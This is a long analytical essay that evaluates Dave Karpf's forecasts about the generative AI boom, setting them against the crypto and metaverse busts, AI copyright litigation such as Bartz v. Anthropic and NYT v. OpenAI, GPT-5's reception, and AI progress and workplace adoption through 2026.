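# Dave Karpf's predictions that the generative AI boom would follow earlier technology bubbles

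## Karpf's argument from crypto, the metaverse and the dotcom years

Dave Karpf is a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how people have written about the digital future. From late 2022 he argued in magazines and in his newsletter, *The Future, Now and Then*, that the promises made for generative AI would shrink as earlier technology promises had. Generative AI is software, such as the chatbot ChatGPT, that produces text, images or code after training on large amounts of existing material. Karpf mainly compared it with cryptocurrency, the dotcom boom of the 1990s and the metaverse, a virtual world that people would enter through headsets.

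Karpf came to the subject from politics. He told Hendrix (2022), in *Rescuing the Future from Silicon Valley*, that he had spent about 15 years in various roles with the Sierra Club, an American environmental organization, and had written two books on how advocacy groups use the internet. In 2018 he read all 25 years of the technology magazine WIRED in about six weeks to compare what its writers had expected with what happened.

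Karpf found that from 1993 to about 2008, people forecast upheaval and a good deal of it happened. Every three to five years, the ways people reached the internet, what they did there and the dominant companies all changed. After the iPhone, the forecasts continued in the same tone, but the changes stopped. Bitcoin was supposed to be the future around 2011, and its promoters were still saying so in 2022, when 3D printing was still a niche. Karpf had made the same mistake in a 2012 article on research methods, where he wrote that the internet of 2022 would surely be radically different. By his count, the big companies in 2022 were the same ones, plus TikTok.

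### How a promise raises money

Over several years of posts and interviews, Karpf built up an argument that technology bubbles follow the same sequence. First, a promised future attracts money. Promoters treat each new product as proof that change is fast, and they tell critics to wait. When the product arrives, it does less than they promised, but by then attention has moved to something else.

Karpf (2024) developed the financial part of his argument most fully in *Silicon Valley runs on Futurity*, where he tried to explain why technology shares recovered so strongly in 2023 from the crash of 2022. Netflix had fallen from $597 to $295 a share and climbed back to $487. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that spent 2023 fighting its regulator, had fallen from $251 to $35 and climbed back to $174. The industry's news that year was mostly bad except for generative AI, which lost money but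 gave investors a story about enormous profits later. Karpf used "futurity" to mean the promised future of a technology, which companies use to raise money and attention now. He argued that investors do not value a company like an ordinary business as long as it keeps the story going. Swartz (2023) had already used the word in *If it's a Ponzi, get in early*, which described money as a way to "do futurity", since people accept it today only because they expect others to accept it tomorrow.

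The share prices are weaker evidence for this than Karpf suggested. Airbnb, Uber and DoorDash also rebounded, though they did not have much to tell investors about AI. Such a broad recovery could reflect a change in the economy as well as a change of mood. *The Great Unwind of Crypto and Growth*, by the crypto data company Artemis Analytics, attributes the across-the-board rise after 2022 to falling inflation and interest-rate cuts. As Karpf pointed out, rates stayed high through 2023, so the economic explanation for that year has to rely on investors expecting cuts.

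Karpf traces the belief that each product proves the pace of change to Moore's law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. In his account, technologists extended the forecast from chips to society and concluded that regulators could not understand anything that moved so fast and should leave it alone.

In 2021 Karpf argued in WIRED that people did not much want virtual-reality headsets, and supporters of the technology answered that it was too soon to judge. Karpf conceded to Hendrix that they could be right and that he might look like an idiot in ten years. But enthusiasts had talked about virtual reality the same way in the 1980s and 1990s, and he thought that at some point people have to judge a product on its performance.

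Karpf acknowledged early that generative AI did not fit the pattern neatly. In *Money Will Kill ChatGPT’s Magic*, an article for The Atlantic, Karpf (2022) wrote that the metaverse, blockchain and self-driving cars had "plodded along" for a decade, and that AI was the one exception because it "got startlingly good in 2022". He still expected disappointment, for commercial reasons. ChatGPT was free to use but expensive to run, and in *What happens after the ChatGPT free-trial period ends?*, Karpf (2022) called the free version essentially a marketing campaign. Because industries build toward revenue over time, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, would not go on providing the free tool for everyone that some people imagined. On this view, the promise can still fail even if the technology works, because what users end up with depends on who pays.

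Web3 was a plan to rebuild the internet on the blockchain, the shared database behind cryptocurrencies. In *Bitcoin is worth $100,000*, Karpf (2024) observed that the people who had promoted Web3 on LinkedIn had rebranded themselves as promoters of generative AI.

### Where he placed generative AI

Some critics went further than Karpf. Doctorow (2023) equated AI hype with crypto hype in his headline, *The AI hype bubble is the new crypto hype bubble*. In a New Year's post, Karpf (2024) called generative AI "much more real" than Web3 or the metaverse and ranked the three by comparing them to gaming products. AI was a PlayStation 5, a huge improvement on the PlayStation 3 but still a game console. The metaverse was the headset he had grown bored with and put away in a closet. Web3 was the crypto game Axie Infinity, and he joked that one of its big investors now pretended it had never existed.

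Karpf expected AI to keep improving, but he did not think it was on the way to artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He guessed that its effect would eventually be about as large as that of word processing. In June 2022, before ChatGPT existed, he had already told Hendrix that of Silicon Valley's three favorite futures, AI had the best claim to real breakthroughs, though he thought the underlying science had hardly changed. He said he did not know what technology shares would do in 2024, except that he expected the big companies to rise and fall together.

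### The exchange with Casey Newton

In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton challenged the skeptics in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* (Newton, 2024). He sorted AI's critics into two camps. Those outside the industry mostly held that AI "is fake and sucks", while those who built or studied the systems mostly held that it was real and dangerous. Newton sided with the second camp. He cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and technology companies' plans to spend a quarter of a trillion dollars on AI infrastructure in the following year. He granted that investors sometimes misjudge a whole sector, including crypto, but thought they were usually right on average. He put most weight on a file he kept of actual uses of AI, including restoring the voice of a patient with the nerve disease ALS and joining fragments of the epic of Gilgamesh.

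Newton's sharpest criticism was that skeptics focused on what AI did badly while engineers kept extending what it could do. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of the technology, had enjoyed publishing questions that OpenAI's early models got wrong. GPT-4, released in 2023, answered them correctly. Marcus replied that companies train their models on the published examples and that the models still fail on slight variations. Newton worried that people who expected AI to vanish would not prepare for the harm it could do.

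Karpf (2024), in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, agreed that GPT-4 was much more capable than GPT-3 and that skeptics' refusal to admit progress could be frustrating. But he objected to Newton's division of critics into those who think AI is fake and those who think it is dangerous. Most skeptics, he wrote, think AI is dangerous because it does not work as advertised. His example was ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that tells police where someone has fired a gun. Early on, journalists assumed it worked and asked about privacy. In 2024 an audit found that it was wasting New York officers' time. Critics who debate only whether a product is too powerful can miss that it doesn't work until after a city has bought it.

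Karpf also argued that predictions deserve less leeway the more power stands behind them. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that AI would replace radiologists within five years, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that its technology would "solve all of physics". Karpf called claims like Altman's "load-bearing predictions" because their purpose is to bring in resources, and no one has to return the money if they fail. His rule is a sensible way to decide whose predictions to check, but it is little help in deciding who will be right, since a forecast can raise money and also come true.

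Other critics also rejected Newton's two camps. Willison (2024) noted in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* that Benjamin Riley, an educator who writes about AI, had proposed at least nine. Marcus said in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out* that few skeptics denied the rapid gains of 2020 to 2022, and that the dispute was over whether those gains would continue at the same pace.

Newton had the better evidence on the narrower question of whether AI was a real innovation, and Karpf did not contest it. Karpf doubted that the investment would pay off. He thought $20 monthly subscriptions could not cover it, so the companies needed to disrupt medicine, law, education and defense. A product with 300 million users might satisfy Newton's test and still fall well short of disrupting those fields.

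### Three meanings of "deflate"

Karpf's January 2024 post looked ahead to the moment when the AI "hype bubble starts to deflate". Hype here means public promises that run ahead of what a technology does at the time, and a bubble is a period when investment and prices exceed what later earnings can justify. So the phrase can cover three different events:

- **Attention falls.** Reporters, advertisers and the public lose interest.
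- **Prices fall.** Shares, tokens or company valuations drop.
- **The technology delivers less than its promoters promised.** This can happen whatever attention and prices do.

These three things don't always happen together. In the dotcom crash, share prices collapsed but the internet kept spreading. A forecaster who says only that a boom will deflate can claim success if any of the three happens, so the forecast is too easy to fulfil.

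### What became of the metaverse and crypto

Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021 to mark its bet on the metaverse. Its Reality Labs division, which makes headsets and smart glasses, lost $4.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, bringing its total losses close to $88 billion, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026). In the third quarter, the division had revenue of $443 million and an operating loss of $4.13 billion, according to 杨's *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (2026), a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews. Karpf told Hendrix in 2022 that the virtual-reality business was "spending billions and billions to make millions", which is still true of the division four years later. Meta expects the division's losses to fall slowly, from $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 to about $15 billion in 2027. Because part of the money goes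 into smart glasses, the division's total losses overstate what the virtual world alone has cost.

People lost interest in the metaverse long before money stopped going into it. Commentators were calling it dead in 2023, and by July 2026 Meta's quarterly report was mainly about AI and smart glasses. The market's valuation of the metaverse is harder to measure, because nobody can buy shares in it. According to Artemis Analytics, Meta's shares fell 77% from their peak in the 2022 crash, slightly more than crypto as a whole. But Meta's share price is a poor guide to how virtual reality is doing, because nearly all of the company's revenue comes from Facebook, Instagram and its other apps ($64.2 billion of $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026).

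Bitcoin began 2022 at $47,733 and ended it at $16,583. In December 2024 it passed $100,000. Karpf wrote the next day that it still had no legitimate use and that its price rested on wealthy investors betting that other wealthy investors would expect it to rise. He predicted that this would end badly, but "probably not soon". One reader replied that Bitcoin, as Karpf described it, was basically gold, whose price also has little to do with its practical uses.

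The same post poses a problem for the theory of futurity. Karpf remarked that the recovery had been quiet, without the stadium names and Super Bowl advertisements of 2021 and 2022. The industry had spent almost $200 million on the 2024 American election, and he concluded that it no longer needed to make the blockchain seem like the future. If he is right, prices can reach a record after the story about the future has lost its appeal.

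Bitcoin then fell from a peak of almost $125,000 to below $71,000 by early 2026, close to its level before the 2024 election, as Krugman recounted in *Is This Crypto's Fimbulwinter?* He attributed part of the fall to President Trump's falling approval and doubts about crypto-friendly policy. On February 6, 2026, Karpf published *On Crypto Crashes and Fake Money*, about the $2 trillion that the crypto market had lost. Such totals need careful reading because "lost" value may be money someone paid in or only a gain on paper, as Dissent's *The Crypto Crisis* explained of an earlier crash. On December 2, 2026, Bitcoin stood at $59,818, down about a third in a year, according to *Current price of Bitcoin for December 2, 2026* (Hostetler, 2026).

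Karpf was right about the direction, and 14 months fairly fits "probably not soon". Yet Bitcoin still costs more than three times what it did at the end of 2022. Crypto had also crashed in 2011, 2014–15 and 2018, and another boom followed each time. His verdict on crypto's usefulness has held up better. In *Abandon all hope, ye who enter here*, Krugman likewise found that the industry had had very little success in finding legal uses for its products.

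Crypto and the metaverse both delivered much less than their promoters had promised, and both lost the public's attention. But Bitcoin set price records after the publicity had faded, and Meta kept spending billions a year on the metaverse after commentators had written it off. The comparison supports Karpf's expectation that the promises made for AI will shrink, but it offers very little evidence about when, or whether, investors will pull out.

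### What a few chosen cases can show

Karpf also picked crypto and the metaverse knowing how they had gone so far. Someone who started from the smartphone, Wi-Fi and online search would expect promises to come true, since the smartphone met or beat most of what its makers promised. Reading WIRED's whole archive partly guards against this selection problem because the magazine covered the successes too. But Karpf's examples of failure come mostly from the years after 2008, and he told Hendrix that the evangelists had, in a sense, been right for the 10 or 15 years before that. An estimate of how often such promises come true therefore depends on which years of the archive one reads.

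Meta's losses show that a rich and well-informed company can spend tens of billions of dollars on a product few people want, which weakens Newton's argument from the size of AI budgets but not his argument from use. Karpf attributed the metaverse's failure mainly to its builders' mistaken assumption that users would come. ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users when Karpf answered Newton, so that explanation does not carry over to AI.

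Karpf's own record also weakens the argument. In 2012 he expected two decades of rapid change to continue for another, just as the change was slowing. A forecast that AI will have modest effects, based on the quiet decade after the iPhone, could be wrong in the opposite way if change speeds up again. His Atlantic article had already singled out generative AI as the exception to that decade.

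## The prediction that copyright law would restrain AI companies

For the first of his two main predictions for AI in 2024, Karpf compared AI with Napster, which, unlike the metaverse, had been hugely popular. Tens of millions of people used Napster to swap music for free around 2000, but the record companies shut it down in court.

Karpf wrote that the "Ghost of Napster" would visit the AI industry, which would "bend in response to the force of copyright law" and of the biggest copyright holders. He had made the same forecast days earlier in the Foreign Policy article *An AI Future Is Much Shakier Than You Think* (2023), where he suspected that 2024 would remind people of Napster and other failed digital futures.

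Karpf was answering an argument he often heard from AI's promoters, that ChatGPT is here to stay, so if copyright law gets in the way of collecting training text, the law will have to change. The day after The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, the author and systems architect Daniel Jeffries wrote that the newspaper had "a near zero probability of winning" and that licensing training data would not work. *Why The New York Times might win its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI*, published in the newsletter Understanding AI, replied that AI developers needed to take such suits seriously.

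### Napster's rise and closure

Napster launched in 1999. It let users download, for free, songs that others had copied from CDs they bought. The songs stayed on users' computers, while Napster ran the central index for finding them. Karpf compared it to handing out infinite mix tapes, though to the music industry it looked a lot like theft.

Free sharing seemed unstoppable because so many people did it and were hard to catch. Karpf quoted the internet activist John Perry Barlow, who argued in Wired in 2000 that no law could be enforced against a huge population that saw nothing wrong with breaking it and could easily do so without being detected.

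The record companies sued Napster in December 1999, and it shut down in July 2001 after losing in a federal appeals court. The law professor Pamela Samuelson (2025) explains that Napster did not copy the songs itself, but the courts held it responsible for its users' copying because of its central index and search function. Many users moved to services without a central index, such as Kazaa. Licensed alternatives took longer to appear, with Apple opening its iTunes store in 2003 and Spotify launching in 2008.

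Karpf concluded that copyright law had not bent to the new technology, although he granted that streaming had not been great for musicians. *The Evitability of Copyright Changes Due to Generative ‘A.I.’*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, called the comparison apt but the lesson incomplete. It argued that piracy had continued and that licensing would not necessarily kill ChatGPT. It added that Napster had been something of an underground effort, whereas powerful, wealthy companies were determined to make AI work.

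The Napster case also suggests that one year was too short. Napster shut down about 19 months after it was sued. At that pace, The New York Times could have expected a result in mid-2025.

### Where AI training resembles file sharing

Napster's users got whole songs that they might otherwise have bought. Developers of large language models, the kind of generative AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, copy books and articles to train the models, but users mostly get new text.

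The difference matters because of fair use, the US rule that allows some copying of protected works without permission. Judges weigh four factors, which the law firm Willkie lists in *Fair Use or Foul Play* (2026): the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market or value. Copying for a new purpose, which lawyers call "transformative", is more likely to qualify, while downloading a song to listen to it has almost no chance.

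AI companies come much closer to Napster in two other respects. Some got books from pirate libraries, in Meta's case partly through peer-to-peer file sharing, and chatbots sometimes reproduce protected text. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorized song lyrics, because prompts could make the models reproduce them, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026). Anthropic, the maker of Claude, faces similar claims from music publishers in California. Like Napster's lawyers, who lost, it points to the users. It argues that they, not Anthropic, cause any lyrics to appear, as PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) recounts.

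### 2024: more lawsuits and the first big licenses

Karpf expected 2024 to be decisive, and *Copyright law is AI's 2024 battlefield* (Axios, 2024) also said the year could bring significant rulings. But no American court decided that year whether training an AI model on copyrighted works was fair use.

More copyright holders sued AI companies that year. Eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital, including the Chicago Tribune and the New York Daily News, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The Times had tried to negotiate before suing, but the Alden papers did not, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR). The major record labels sued the AI music companies Suno and Udio, three authors sued Anthropic, and five Canadian news companies sued OpenAI.

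Other publishers signed paid deals with AI companies. OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, $250 million over five years. Columbia University's Tow Center estimated that OpenAI's publicly disclosed news deals totaled about $300 million, according to Oxford Analytica.

These deals are the best evidence that Karpf was right about 2024, but they are ambiguous. A company might buy a license because it fears losing in court. It might also want new articles for its chatbot to draw on, which it would need even if training on old ones were legal. The prediction mostly failed for 2024. Lawsuits multiplied and some companies paid for licenses, but no court forced the industry to change its practices.

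### 2025: two wins on training and a bill for piracy

In the first ruling, in February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas held that ROSS Intelligence, an AI legal-research startup, had infringed Thomson Reuters' copyright by using its material to train a competing search tool. ROSS's tool was not generative AI, so the decision left the main question open.

Two federal judges in California addressed that question in the same week of June. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on lawfully acquired books was fair use and "quintessentially transformative". He also allowed Anthropic to scan print books it had bought. But he rejected the fair use defense for downloading millions of books from pirate sites to keep in a permanent library, and he left that claim for trial.

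In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against 13 authors but warned other companies not to take much comfort from the ruling. He wrote that the authors had "made the wrong arguments and failed to develop a record" for the right one, market dilution. This is the idea that a model trained on books can flood the market with competing books, even if those books don't copy the originals. Alsup had rejected this idea and compared it to complaining that schools teach children to write well. In April 2026, the authors' claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them was still open, according to JD Supra's *Out of the Shadow Library* (2026).

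The disagreement over market dilution matters more for Karpf's prediction than the one over piracy. A company can avoid liability for piracy by buying the books it trains on, but if dilution counts against fair use, it may be liable even then. The US Copyright Office also took the dilution argument seriously in a 2025 report on AI training, though its views do not bind judges.

Anthropic settled the claims over the pirated library before trial, agreeing to pay at least $1.5 billion. Alsup had let the three authors represent the owners of hundreds of thousands of other books, and the law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work. Dan Cohen, who writes the newsletter Humane Ingenuity, noted that the total could have passed $100 billion and put the company out of business.

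The settlement comes to about $3,000 a book, or 2% of the maximum. A judge gave it final approval in July 2026. By then, authors and publishers had claimed about 91% of the more than 482,000 books (Associated Press, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, ABC News, 2026). One of the plaintiffs' lawyers called the settlement the largest known copyright recovery.

In the settlement, Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files, and in return the authors gave up only their claims over its conduct up to August 25, 2025, according to The IPKat's *What is the value of a pirated book copied to train LLMs?*. Anthropic did not get a license for future training, but it did not need one from these authors because Alsup had already ruled that training was fair use. Charles Graeber, one of the three authors who sued, was proud of the result but hesitated to call it an all-out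 win, according to NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*.

Karpf's prediction therefore came partly true, about a year late. Anthropic paid heavily for the conduct that most resembled Napster's, and won on the training. AI's promoters had said that the law would have to change to allow this, but Alsup found that the fair use rule already did.

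### 2026: an appeal and two open cases

By April 3, 2026, there were 100 copyright suits against AI companies in the United States, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026). In *AI Trends for 2026* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster wrote that judges were moving toward agreement that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative. It also noted sharp disagreements on other issues and thought final answers were unlikely in 2026.

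On September 29 the Third Circuit became the first appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use, and it sided with the copyright owner by upholding the decision against ROSS. A contractor had written about 25,000 practice memos for ROSS, drawing many of their questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters attaches to judges' opinions. ROSS then trained its search engine on the memos. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS wanted to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and had used its material for a very similar purpose.

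Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) that the reasoning should worry generative AI companies. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance, a group that favors broad fair use, argues that the court got the law wrong. The ruling probably threatens some AI products more than others. A chatbot that answers questions about the day's news competes with a newspaper much as ROSS competed with Thomson Reuters, but it is harder to say that Claude competes with any particular novel.

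In March, the music publishers' case against Anthropic looked like the only generative AI case with a good chance of a fair use ruling in 2026. A hearing was set for July, but the judge did not hear the arguments until October. On October 21, she seemed open to the idea that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers, as Law360 reported in *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

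*The New York Times v. OpenAI*, the case that prompted much of the debate in early 2024, had no fair use ruling as of November 2, 2026. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Times and the other publishers now claim infringement of 10.8 million works. The Justice Department has sided with OpenAI on fair use, so the government is now opposing the restraint that Karpf expected copyright law to impose. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took a middle position, telling the court that training ChatGPT was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not.

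### What the companies paid and what they changed

The $1.5 billion settlement was a serious cost for Anthropic when it agreed to pay in the third quarter of 2025, because its revenue for that quarter was $1.4 billion. A year later, its quarterly revenue was $17 billion, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November 2026. At that rate, the company takes in $1.5 billion in about eight days. OpenAI's deal with News Corp averages $50 million a year, or roughly half a day's revenue, based on the $10 billion that The Next Web reported for OpenAI's third quarter of 2026. Neither payment is large enough to hold these companies back now.

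There is less evidence that copyright law changed how AI companies train their models. According to Alsup's order, Anthropic grew wary of pirated books for legal reasons and in 2024, the year Karpf named, began buying print copies in bulk, many of them second-hand, and scanning them. This was a real change, but authors earn nothing from the sale of used books, and Anthropic still did not ask permission. In April 2026 it told the court in the music case that it had trained Claude on the publishers' lyrics along with billions of other copyrighted works, and defended this as fair use.

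AI music has followed the Napster story more closely. Universal and Warner have settled with Udio, and Warner has settled with Suno. Both startups agreed in these settlements to build services on licensed music, and Suno said its new licensed models would replace the old ones. Here copyright owners did change what a company trains on. However, Suno and Udio are much smaller than OpenAI, and they make songs that compete directly with the labels' music.

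The Times case could still force a bigger change. US law normally sets damages of at least $750 for each infringed work. If the publishers won on all 10.8 million works and the court counted each one separately, the minimum would be about $8.1 billion, more than five times the Anthropic settlement.

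## The predictions that AI would be modestly useful and that progress was slowing

Karpf's second prediction for 2024 was that generative AI would matter most where organizations already used machine learning, the broader family of software that learns from examples to sort, tag or score things. The two good uses of AI he had come across in the previous year were both of this kind. A friend at a major technology platform had for years used machine learning to tag posts and flag some of them for human review. Generative AI did those jobs about ten times better with a tenth of the effort, though it still made errors and was not about to replace anyone.

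The other example came from a summit of MoveOn, a progressive American campaign group. Karpf went to the session on AI wondering if the group was chasing a fad. He learned that MoveOn was trying AI on tasks for which it already used machine learning, and was not using it to write original material.

Two anecdotes are weak evidence, and these two share a bias. People who already use machine learning tend to try a new tool on their old tasks first, so they are not the best people to ask about new uses.

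In the same post, Karpf compared AI to word processing and pointed readers to *Living with a Computer*, a 1982 essay by the journalist James Fallows. Word processors took years to lose their bugs, and writers took years to adapt to them. Karpf could not have written his book without one, but he knew not to expect it to help with unrelated tasks such as cooking his dinner. The comparison allows for AI to be widely useful, since nearly every office uses a word processor, but it rules out a change on the scale of electricity.

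### Work that only has to be good enough

In *Five things I believe about actually-existing AI today* (July 2025), Karpf called generative AI a "satisficing technology" and offered this as a rule for telling where it would help. To satisfice is to decide what counts as good enough, work until you get there, and stop. His examples of suitable tasks were a 50-page report that nobody will read, the minutes of a routine video call and an itinerary for a family trip to Disneyland. Karpf dated the word to the 1970s, but Herbert Simon, the social scientist who coined it, was already using it in 1956 in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*.

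Karpf argued that in journalism and medicine, the owners often decide what is good enough, and they may accept a lower standard than reporters or doctors would. So newspapers can get worse even with a tool that could help a good reporter.

He kept the word processor comparison and added that AI would not be a general-purpose technology, one that changes most parts of an economy. He did not use AI for his own writing or teaching because he did not find it useful.

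### GPT-5 and the S-curve

About a week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Karpf argued in *GPT5 and the end of naive AI futurism* that the release had damaged a belief on which the industry's finances depended. He used "naive AI futurism" to mean the belief that AI will keep improving at its recent pace if companies add more computing power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had said in 2024 that expecting artificial general intelligence by 2027 only required "believing in straight lines on a graph". Karpf thought GPT-5 was like a new iPhone, better than the last one but not a new kind of thing.

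Karpf compared the launch of GPT-5 to that of Apple's Vision Pro headset. For about a year, enthusiasts had told critics of virtual reality to wait for Apple. The headset was technically impressive and much better than Meta's, but it solved none of the problems the critics had raised. Karpf thought GPT-5 was similarly an improvement on GPT-4 that fell far short of the promises. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes enthusiastically about AI, had reminded readers that eight months earlier, models could not count the letters in "strawberry". Karpf replied that GPT-5 could not count the Bs in "blueberry".

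The blueberry error is weak evidence about the pace of progress, because how well a model counts letters is a poor guide to how well it writes software. The error does show that a model can fail at something a child can do, which is a good reason to check its work.

Karpf's more general argument was about the shape of growth. He showed readers a steeply rising graph, then zoomed out to reveal it as the lower left part of an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears a limit. He was right that the two are easy to confuse. The figures below compare an S-curve that has a limit of 100 with exponential growth that has no limit. (The formulas are 100/(1 + e^−t) and 100e^t, with t running from −5 to 0.)

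| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve | 0.7 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 11.9 | 26.9 | 50 |
| Exponential | 0.7 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 36.8 | 100 |

For the first three readings, the curves are so close that ordinary measurement error would hide the difference. Even at the sixth reading, when the exponential curve is twice as high as the S-curve, someone who saw only the S-curve might not notice a limit, because each increase is still larger than the one before. The increases start to shrink only after that.

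This is as much a problem for Karpf as for the enthusiasts. If early data cannot show that growth will continue, they also cannot show that it is about to stop, and one disappointing release is not enough to show where the curve bends. Karpf also conflated two curves. He called his graph a standard story about the diffusion of innovations, which concerns how many people adopt a product. But the dispute with the futurists was about how capable the models would become, and capability can rise quickly while adoption is slow.

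Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gave a different reading that month in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* (Mowshowitz, 2025). He agreed that OpenAI had botched the launch and oversold the product. But GPT-5 was a set of models, and he thought at least two of them were the best available in their class. Many people judged the set by the fast version, and the system that chose a model for each question was faulty. They also compared GPT-5 with GPT-4 and ignored the gains OpenAI had released in between, in models such as o1 and o3. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz quoted, thought the improvement from April 2024 to April 2025 was bigger than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

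Karpf ended his post by predicting that critics would spend the next months pointing out how far GPT-5 fell short of its boosters' promises, while the boosters would point out that it was better than GPT-4. This was accurate, but it mostly described an argument already under way. He also correctly predicted that GPT-5 would not bring on another "AI winter", the name for earlier periods when funding and interest collapsed. His last forecast, that people would start judging AI tools by what they do now, came partly true. Programmers took up coding agents in 2026 because they found them useful, but the largest claims about AI are still about its future.

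### Progress after GPT-5

Progress did not level off. By late 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI wrote most of the code at the leading laboratories.

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In August 2025, the month of Karpf's post, Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was more bullish than most. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Scores will now flatten because the test caps them at 100%.

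The research group METR measures progress by the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Most forecasters expected three hours by the end of 2026, and models got there in April. (The day-long tasks are compatible with this figure, because models also finish longer tasks, only less reliably.)

AI progress was most surprising in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, as Live Science reported that month. In October OpenAI released results on 372 more mathematics problems, including a proof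 of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) relayed the view of the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, that the proof uses a completely new construction. It is hard to call such work "good enough", since one wrong step can invalidate a proof.

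Karpf had insisted that critics were only holding AI to the standard its boosters had set. By that standard, the boosters have done better than he expected, although Altman's promise that all of physics would be solved has not come true. Todd found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, and that their six-month promises would have been fairly accurate if read as six to 18 months. He also cited an estimate that events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, the scenario of rapid AI takeoff that Karpf had mocked in his GPT-5 post. The estimate comes from the group behind the scenario, so it deserves some caution.

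Karpf's criticism of the futurists holds up on one point, their explanation for AI's progress, which was much less accurate than their forecast of its pace. By his account, they thought scale was all AI needed. Todd attributes the progress to four sources, only one of which was training larger models on more data. The others were reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers; giving models longer to work on a problem; and building better software around them.

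Karpf has been more candid than the skeptics the computer scientist Scott Aaronson complained of in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), who deny that AI will do something and, once it has, say that no one ever doubted it. In *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, Karpf (2026) granted in September that coding tools had made significant strides. In an interview on November 12, he told Riley (2026), in *Back to the Futurity*, that AI "does keep surprising me" and that it kept passing benchmarks he would not have expected it to pass a year or two earlier. He also said "we can probably call it a general purpose technology", though he disliked the term because people can only apply it in retrospect. This withdrew his claim of July 2025. He still thought the industry's stories about the future were obviously false.

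Karpf has been slower to give up his prediction about machine learning. In September he wrote that coding tools had followed machine learning's path, in that professionals found some new capabilities useful. But in 2024 he had made the narrower prediction that AI would improve tasks machine learning already did. Generative AI's clearest large effect so far has been in coding, which programmers had mostly done themselves, so the prediction failed in its original form.

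A better defense of Karpf's view is that the gains have been uneven across fields. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Newport argued that almost every breakthrough since the summer of 2025 had been in code or mathematics, where the language is highly structured and training material is plentiful. If those conditions explain the progress, it is weak evidence that AI will do as well in law or medicine.

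### Productivity, adoption and jobs

Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expected some once people understood the ideas. The economy as a whole shows a similar gap between what AI can do and what it has changed. Todd reported in October 2026 that AI had not yet had large effects on output or employment, which was what he and most other forecasters had expected. People used AI for about 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, compared with a typical forecast of 4%.

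The effect is hard to see because, by a rough estimate, it is small. If AI assisted 5.7% of all work and saved a quarter of the time on it (a figure chosen only for illustration), the total saving would be about 1.4% of working time. Some of that would go into checking the output, and some into work that nobody needed.

Programming has changed fastest. Most of the more than 300 software developers whom Newport surveyed in the winter of 2025–26 described moving from writing code to directing AI agents. One senior engineer guessed that a week's work now took two days. Months later he reported that features he had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had twice crashed his company's product. His boss had threatened to fire him if it happened again, and he had gone back to writing most of his code by hand. Other developers replied that they had no such trouble, especially on new projects.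 The engineer's story fits Karpf's idea of satisficing fairly well, since the code looked good enough but wasn't good enough for that product.

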